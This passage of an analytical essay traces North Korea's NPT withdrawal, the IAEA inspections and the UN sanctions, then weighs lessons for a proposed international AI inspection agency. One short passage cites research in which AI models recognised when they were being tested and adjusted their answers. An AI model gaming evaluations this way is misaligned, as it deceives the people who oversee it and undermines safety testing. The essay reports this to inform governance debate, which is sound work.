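The second and third steps are weaker, because Article X has no provision for suspending a notice of withdrawal. Its three-month notice period gives the other parties and the Security Council time to respond, which a single day almost ten years later does not. According to Mutalov, most legal experts concluded that good faith requires a reasonable period. North Korea had also promised in the Agreed Framework to "remain a party" to the Treaty, which is hard to reconcile with keeping a notice one day from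 taking effect. Even if the United States had broken the deal by stopping the oil, as North Korea could argue, that would at most release North Korea from its promise, not revive the 1993 notice.

Even if North Korea needed to give a new notice, its announcement of 10 January could arguably serve as one, and the three-month notice period would then have ended on 10 April 2003. The argument about the missing notice therefore affects North Korea's status for only three months. Anyone who thinks North Korea is still a party today needs a different argument, such as one based on its reasons for withdrawing or its earlier breaches.

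Article X does not bar a state in breach from withdrawing, and by January 2003 the Board's finding of non-compliance was almost ten years old. An implied bar would have to rest on the good-faith argument that a state should not escape an inspection by leaving the treaty that requires it, but the text gives that argument little support. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, ending a treaty does not erase the legal consequences of what happened under it. North Korea would remain answerable for what it did as a party, but would not have to readmit inspectors.

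Nobody has formally settled whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. According to the IAEA fact sheet, neither the parties to the Treaty, nor its depositaries (Russia, Britain and the United States), nor the Security Council issued an agreed statement on it. Accepting the withdrawal would have conceded that a state could break the rules and leave at a day's notice. If governments rejected it, they would be insisting on a membership that no government had been able to enforce.

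### The Security Council acts after a nuclear test

The Council discussed the referral on 9 April 2003, the day before North Korea's January notice of withdrawal from the treaty would have expired. It expressed "concern" and said it would follow developments. It imposed no sanctions, in order to leave room for diplomacy, according to Mutalov.

That August China convened the Six-Party Talks with the two Koreas, the United States, Japan and Russia. In a joint statement in September 2005, North Korea agreed to abandon its nuclear programmes, rejoin the Treaty and accept safeguards. The others offered energy and economic cooperation, and the United States promised not to attack. The agreement achieved little, partly because the six governments had different priorities.

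In July 2006 North Korea test-fired several ballistic missiles, and the Council adopted a resolution demanding that it stop. Russia and China kept any mention of Chapter VII, the part of the UN Charter that covers enforcement, out of the text because they feared that Washington would treat it as permission to act alone. On 9 October North Korea tested a nuclear device. Five days later the Council adopted Resolution 1718, which included an arms embargo and a ban on luxury goods. These were the Council's first sanctions on North Korea under Chapter VII, and they came three years and eight months after the Board's referral.

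Resolution 1718 also addressed North Korea's legal status but did not resolve it. The Council demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal, as if the withdrawal might not have taken effect, and that it "return" to the Treaty, as if it had left. It also decided that North Korea must meet the obligations of a party to the Treaty and comply with the terms of its safeguards agreement. This decision was binding, unlike the Council's 1993 appeal, which only "called upon" North Korea to comply. Since October 2006, North Korea has therefore had a duty under the UN Charter to accept safeguards, whether or not it is still a party to the Treaty.

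### The inspectors return, and leave again

In February 2007, at the Six-Party Talks, North Korea agreed to shut down and seal Yongbyon and to invite the agency to monitor the shutdown. Inspectors returned in July, confirmed that the same five facilities had shut down, and installed seals and cameras. Their task was narrow, as it had been during the freeze, and the agency had to ask its members for extra money to continue it.

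In September 2008 North Korea asked the agency to remove its equipment from the reprocessing plant and barred inspectors from the building. The talks broke down the following year over verification and a North Korean rocket launch that drew international condemnation. In April 2009 North Korea ended all cooperation with the agency. The inspectors removed their seals and switched off their cameras on 15 April, according to an IAEA chronology, and left the next day. North Korea had still been a party to the Treaty when its staff cut the seals themselves in 2002, whereas the 2009 expulsion ended a political arrangement between six governments. No inspector has worked in North Korea since this second expulsion.

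### Sanctions without a monitor

North Korea tested again in May 2009, and the Council tightened its sanctions after that test and later ones. The strictest measures, adopted in 2016 and 2017, banned exports of coal, which had brought in $1.2 billion in 2016, or about 40% of export revenue. They also capped oil imports and required governments to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019. Mutalov estimates that nearly 50,000 of these workers were in China and about 30,000 in Russia, and says that neither country seriously considered repatriating them all.

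In its last major resolution, in December 2017, the Council said it "will take action" to cut oil supplies further if North Korea launched another long-range missile. In 2022 North Korea carried out 90 missile tests, more than in any other year. The United States proposed the cut that year, but Russia and China blocked it with their first vetoes of a resolution on North Korea.

In March 2024 Russia used its veto to end the UN expert panel that monitored compliance with the sanctions. The panel had documented Russia's own dealings with North Korea, which was supplying it with arms for the war in Ukraine. That June the two countries signed a mutual defence treaty. The sanctions are still in force, but no UN expert panel now investigates breaches. South Korea, Japan and several Western governments set up their own Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024. It has no UN mandate,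 and Mutalov expects it to have trouble getting states outside the group to cooperate.

### North Korea in 2026

Some governments still reject North Korea's withdrawal. In November 2025 Japan's ambassador to the agency urged it to "fully comply" with the Treaty (Kaifu 2025, *Statement by Ambassador KAIFU Atsushi at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*). In May 2026, during the Treaty's review conference in New York, North Korea's UN ambassador, Kim Song, answered such demands by declaring that the Treaty would not bind his country "under any circumstances whatsoever" (Blackburn 2026, *North Korea not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty, UN envoy says*). Kim added that the country's constitution now enshrined its status as a nuclear-armed state. He called any attempt to make it carry out Treaty obligations a "wanton violation" of international law (Bernama 2026, *N. Korea Not Bound by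 NPT Under Any Circumstances*).

The agency now follows the programme mainly through satellite images. In March 2023 its analysts saw that someone had stripped the soil and plants from a waste store north of the Radiochemical Laboratory at Yongbyon, exposing the tanks underneath. The description resembles the disguised site that Blix asked to inspect in 1993, although the agency does not identify it as the same place. In December 2023 the analysts saw melting ice and steam at the cooling-water outlet of a new light-water reactor at Yongbyon, which North Korea built itself, and concluded that the reactor had started up. Images provide no samples, however, and the IAEA acknowledges that without access it cannot confirm whether a plant is operating, how it is laid out or what it is for.

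On 18 November 2026, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board that North Korea had been extending its original enrichment plant at Yongbyon since mid-September and had finished the exterior by late October. AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026) reports that the 5 MW(e) reactor was probably still running, in its seventh irradiation cycle, and that the light-water reactor had been operating since April. Grossi had already told the Board of another enrichment building at Yongbyon. Enrichment had apparently begun in January in a 2024 annex at Kangson, near Pyongyang, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says*. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) lists Kusong as a third suspected enrichment site. South Korea's unification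 minister said in 2025 that four enrichment plants were running every day, according to ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026).

North Korea does not disclose how many weapons it has. In January 1994 the director of the CIA thought it might have produced one or two. The Federation of American Scientists put the number at about 60 warheads in March 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*.

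## What the case is taken to show, for nuclear inspection and for an AI agency

North Korea is the Treaty's clearest failure to keep a member from getting the bomb. But governments never gave the Treaty or the agency the means to enforce anything, so Peh and Park reject prevention as the test and think it fairer to judge the two by how well they detect violations.

They break detection into three activities. Screening means learning about a state's intentions from what it joins and what it refuses. Monitoring means collecting data on its nuclear activities, and verification means checking its declarations and following up on anything that does not fit. They argue that all three worked in North Korea. The country's long refusal to join the Treaty, and then to sign a safeguards agreement, revealed how little it cared about non-proliferation. The inspectors' samples then contradicted its initial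 report, and the Board responded to that dispute with a referral.

Peh and Park also explain why governments with satellites still needed an agency for this. Satellites could find a disguised waste store, but dating the plutonium required a sample. Governments are also reluctant to publish intelligence that might expose their sources, but they can share it privately with an agency that has strict confidentiality rules and can check it. The Security Council could therefore base its 1993 resolution on the Board's finding instead of on American intelligence.

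Screening is the weakest part of the argument. A state reveals something whether it stays out or joins late, so it is hard to see how screening could ever fail. Peh and Park accept that the other two activities did fail in Iraq before 1991.

Their study ends with North Korea's withdrawal in January 2003, because they consider its status after that "a political question, rather than a functional matter". This leaves out the best test of their argument, since they claim both that the agency detected something and that detection makes enforcement possible. The Board's 2003 referral to the Council was well documented, but the Council imposed no sanctions until North Korea tested a bomb and announced the test itself. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that a separate network of sensors, built for the treaty banning nuclear tests, has detected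 all six of the country's known tests.

There are problems before 2003 as well. Peh and Park concede that the 1994 deal confined inspectors to the frozen plants, which prevented the agency from detecting the enrichment programme. They also write that by early 1993 monitoring had "already accomplished its primary detection mission". But the agency never learned whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams, which would have shown a false declaration, or kilograms, which could have been enough for a bomb.

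### What governments repaired, and what they left alone

Governments improved detection through the Additional Protocol of 1997, mainly in response to the failure in Iraq, though Peh and Park count the dispute with North Korea as a second cause. As Baker describes the protocol, a state that signs must report much more, including other buildings on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, and factories that make equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit these at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take environmental samples anywhere else in the country, but a state that cannot provide access need only make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy them another way.

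The protocol would have suited the dispute of 1992. One of the suspected waste stores stood close to the Radiochemical Laboratory, so the agency could have claimed access to it as a building on a nuclear site, without a special inspection, which amounts to an accusation. But a state can decline to sign the protocol, and North Korea could have refused entry under it as it did under Article 73. The protocol has also had little testing. Baker knows of no state that tried to build or run a secret fuel plant while bound by one, though inspectors using the protocol found traces of undeclared nuclear work in Iran. The process is also slow, and at the end of 2021 the agency was still evaluating whether there was undeclared material in 60 of the 132 states that had both agreements in force.

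Goldschmidt (2018), a former head of the agency's safeguards department, writes in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* that nothing comparable followed North Korea's withdrawal in 2003. Goldschmidt notes that in the same year inspectors found an enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran and Libya gave up a secret weapons programme. The Board agreed to raise the safeguards budget by 22% over four years, but governments gave the agency no new powers. One likely reason is that governments could strengthen detection through an optional agreement, whereas dealing with withdrawal means restricting either every treaty member's right to leave or the veto of the Security Council's five permanent members.

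Goldschmidt mainly blames China, which opposed effective sanctions until 2017. China feared that a collapse in North Korea would send refugees across the border and bring American troops up to it. According to Goldschmidt, the Security Council passed no resolution condemning North Korea for thirteen years after the first referral. That is slightly too harsh, since the Council acted against North Korea's missile launches in July 2006. The proposed remedies would have the Council commit itself before anyone knows which state will be the offender.

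| Goldschmidt's proposal | How it would work | How it fits the North Korean case |
|---|---|---|
| Wider access after a breach | Once the agency finds non-compliance, the Council automatically grants it temporary extra rights, covering military sites, documents and individuals | North Korea would have had a duty under the UN Charter to open the waste sites in 1993, but could still have refused |
| A deadline | If the state has not complied within 60 days, the Council meets at once to consider sanctions | The Council would have faced a vote around June 1993, and China could have vetoed |
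| Withdrawal as a threat to peace | The Council declares in advance that any notice of withdrawal threatens international peace, and meets immediately | The Council would have met in January 2003 instead of April |
| Restraint in using the veto | The permanent members state that none of them intends to veto sanctions on a withdrawing state alone | Russia and China vetoed together in 2022, which such a pledge would allow |
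| Safeguards that outlast the Treaty | States sign agreements for individual facilities, which do not lapse on withdrawal, before they import sensitive technology | North Korea built its own reactors, and its 1977 agreement of this type did not keep inspectors in the country |

Goldschmidt also wants the Board to refer breaches faster, but that lesson comes from Iran. The Board referred North Korea promptly both times. None of the proposals would abolish the veto, and Goldschmidt claims only that they would make early sanctions more likely and so deter other states from following North Korea's example.

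Peh and Park warn that stricter rules can also provoke states to push back or leave. If the Treaty had not allowed withdrawal, North Korea might have stayed outside it, as India and Pakistan did, even if that meant giving up the Soviet reactors it wanted. Inspectors would then never have taken samples at Yongbyon.

### Four claims about AI

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have pointed to the IAEA as a model for governing AI. In most versions of the idea, an international body would inspect large data centres and check AI systems against agreed safety standards. Writers on this "IAEA for AI" draw four claims from nuclear history and cite North Korea as evidence for only some of them.

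One lesson drawn from the case is that a treaty with an exit clause is fragile. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, propose that research institutions should be able to veto military uses of their AI work. They note that North Korea left the Treaty and conclude that "voluntary governance frameworks have inherent fragility". The case is more worrying than that, because North Korea's obligations were binding for as long as it was a member. North Korea is also a clear counterexample to their claim that violations of the Treaty brought sanctions automatically, "without requiring additional political negotiation".

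Rost (2026) makes the point about exit more carefully in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which grades the IAEA and five arrangements for governing AI on six standards from political theory. Rost rates the IAEA "strong" on accountability but only "strained" on corrigibility, by which Rost means the power of outsiders to correct or halt what they oversee. The lower rating is partly because any member may leave on 90 days' notice, "as North Korea demonstrated in 2003". In fact, North Korea gave one day's notice, and no government could make it wait.

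The second claim is that an agency without its own force depends on the great powers. Rost and Sahoo and colleagues both observe that states with a veto can protect their allies. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) makes the argument most fully, using cases other than North Korea: the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, Russia's protection of Syria after Syria used chemical weapons, and Russia's own reported use of them in Ukraine. A longer study by Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), *Governing dual-use technologies*, also uses Iran as its example of a state defying the IAEA. Brundage supports creating an AI agency in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, written while Iran was being bombed. Brundage notes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings there, and that agreement on the facts did not prevent a war.

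Others claim that inspection is worth having even when enforcement fails, because it provides time and information. Baker argues in a footnote that North Korea kept to the 1994 deal for years, so the deal "likely slowed down" its weapons programme, which fits the record of the freeze. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites North Korea as an example of the "residual power" of agreements to influence a state that has broken them. Its evidence is that many governments never recognised the withdrawal and that some analysts thought North Korea was keeping its return to the Treaty as a bargaining chip. The analysts' view dates from 2010, and North Korea's statements in 2026 make it hard to maintain.

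The fourth claim is that the comparison between AI and nuclear technology fails anyway. Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz argue this in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), which does not mention North Korea. They give three reasons. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. Its strategic value grows gradually, whereas even one crude bomb changes a state's position. And AI has no ingredient that suppliers can withhold as they withhold plutonium and enriched uranium.

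North Korea complicates the last of these reasons, because its choice of reactor left foreign suppliers with little to withhold. Advanced AI chips may be easier to control. Brundage points out that nine states have nuclear weapons, but there is only one TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of these chips, and only one ASML, the Dutch company whose machines TSMC uses. Kahn and Horowitz expect this advantage to fade. Smugglers already take restricted chips into China, Chinese firms have a strong incentive to catch up, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

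### What an inspector could measure

The agency caught North Korea because plutonium retains physical evidence of its history. Rost argues that AI capabilities leave no equivalent evidence, since a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem determining the quantity of North Korea's plutonium.

A bigger difference is that plutonium does not behave differently when an inspector is present. Rost cites research in which AI models recognised with up to 80% accuracy when they were being tested, and writes that such models adjust their answers. Rost adds that an inspector may need to be as capable as an advanced model to judge it, a problem that does not arise in counting centrifuges.

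Many proposals would therefore measure computing power instead. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to limit the number of calculations a developer may use to train a model, and mention 10^25 as a possible first ceiling. Inspectors could count chips much as they count fuel rods. But while physics sets the amount of plutonium a bomb needs, better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability, so the ceiling would have to keep falling. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ask a panel of experts to keep revising it.

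Counting chips would also show inspectors what a state could train, but not what it has trained. Environmental samples filled that gap in nuclear inspections, and Baker finds no obvious analogue for AI. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, though, and Baker is fairly optimistic about AI. If engineers can develop ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments set up even a limited inspection system early, Baker expects the remaining difficulties to be no worse than those that states overcame in nuclear arms control.

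In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) assesses which of 24 agency tools could work for AI. Krawec rates compulsory inventories of data-centre hardware "low" in feasibility because they need a body with the power to demand them, and a database of public information "high" because it needs nobody's consent. The agency can now monitor North Korea only from outside, which shows the risk of relying on public information alone.

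### How much time there would be

North Korea tested its first nuclear device thirteen and a half years after the IAEA Board first referred the country to the Security Council, and almost four years after it first expelled the inspectors. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take hours or even seconds, while others might take months, but says nobody knows yet.

The figures in Al Ramiah and colleagues allow a rough calculation for one kind of violation. Besides the ceiling of 10^25 calculations, they mention 10^20 calculations per second as a size at which a group of linked chips might attract closer scrutiny. The shortest time in which such a cluster could reach the ceiling is:

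10^25 ÷ 10^20 = 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours

Real clusters run well below their theoretical speed, so two to four days is more realistic. The IAEA had to give North Korea a week's notice of an ad hoc inspection, and a developer could begin and finish the forbidden training in that time.

Diplomatic delay would matter even more for an AI agency. The same paper reports that the computing power used to train leading models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years, or about 4.5 times a year. At that rate, the largest training runs would grow about 250-fold in three years and eight months, the time between the 2003 referral and the first sanctions.

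An AI agreement, however, might not need to last as long. Wasil argues that its purpose should be to give researchers time to learn how to control advanced AI, not to prevent such systems for ever. The eight-year freeze in North Korea looks like a failure of nuclear policy because the country later built a bomb, but an eight-year delay in building a dangerous AI system could be very valuable if researchers used the time well.

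### Whom the agency would inspect

North Korea was poor and isolated, and none of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council wanted it to have the bomb, though Al Ramiah and colleagues list it among the "powerful actors" against whom the Treaty struggled. It escaped early sanctions because China feared the consequences of imposing them. The Treaty avoided the harder problem of restraining the strongest states by letting the five existing nuclear powers keep their weapons.

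An AI agency could not avoid that problem, because the leading AI states, the United States and China, both have a veto in the Security Council. Peh and Park do not discuss AI, but they say that their argument about detection applies best where an inspectorate has a formal link to a body that can coerce the offender. The Security Council cannot be that body when the offender is one of its permanent members. Sahoo and colleagues recommend rules to stop powerful actors from shielding themselves, but the institutions they design are for universities, funders, conferences and online repositories, not governments.

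The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow may be a closer precedent, because each side inspected the other with no higher authority above them. Baker finds only one accusation of a serious secret breach in the three treaties with the most thorough inspections. But great powers also pull out of treaties. The United States left one of the three after accusing Russia of that breach, and Russia suspended its part in another, New START, in 2023, as Wasil and colleagues recount.

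Withdrawal would matter less if a state could not continue the forbidden work after it left. Goldschmidt's permanent safeguards are a legal attempt to prevent this. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a technical one, although they present it as a way to punish violations and do not apply it to withdrawal. Advanced chips would need a licence to run, and regulators could revoke the licence or make the chips shut down. After expelling the inspectors in 2002, North Korea still had a reactor that it could run with its own staff and uranium, whereas a state that lost its chip licences would be unable to run its data centres.

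The paper acknowledges that the hardware for this is not ready. The lock would also work only against states that buy their chips from others. A country that designed and made its own chips could leave out the lock, and would be as independent of foreign suppliers as North Korea was with its uranium.
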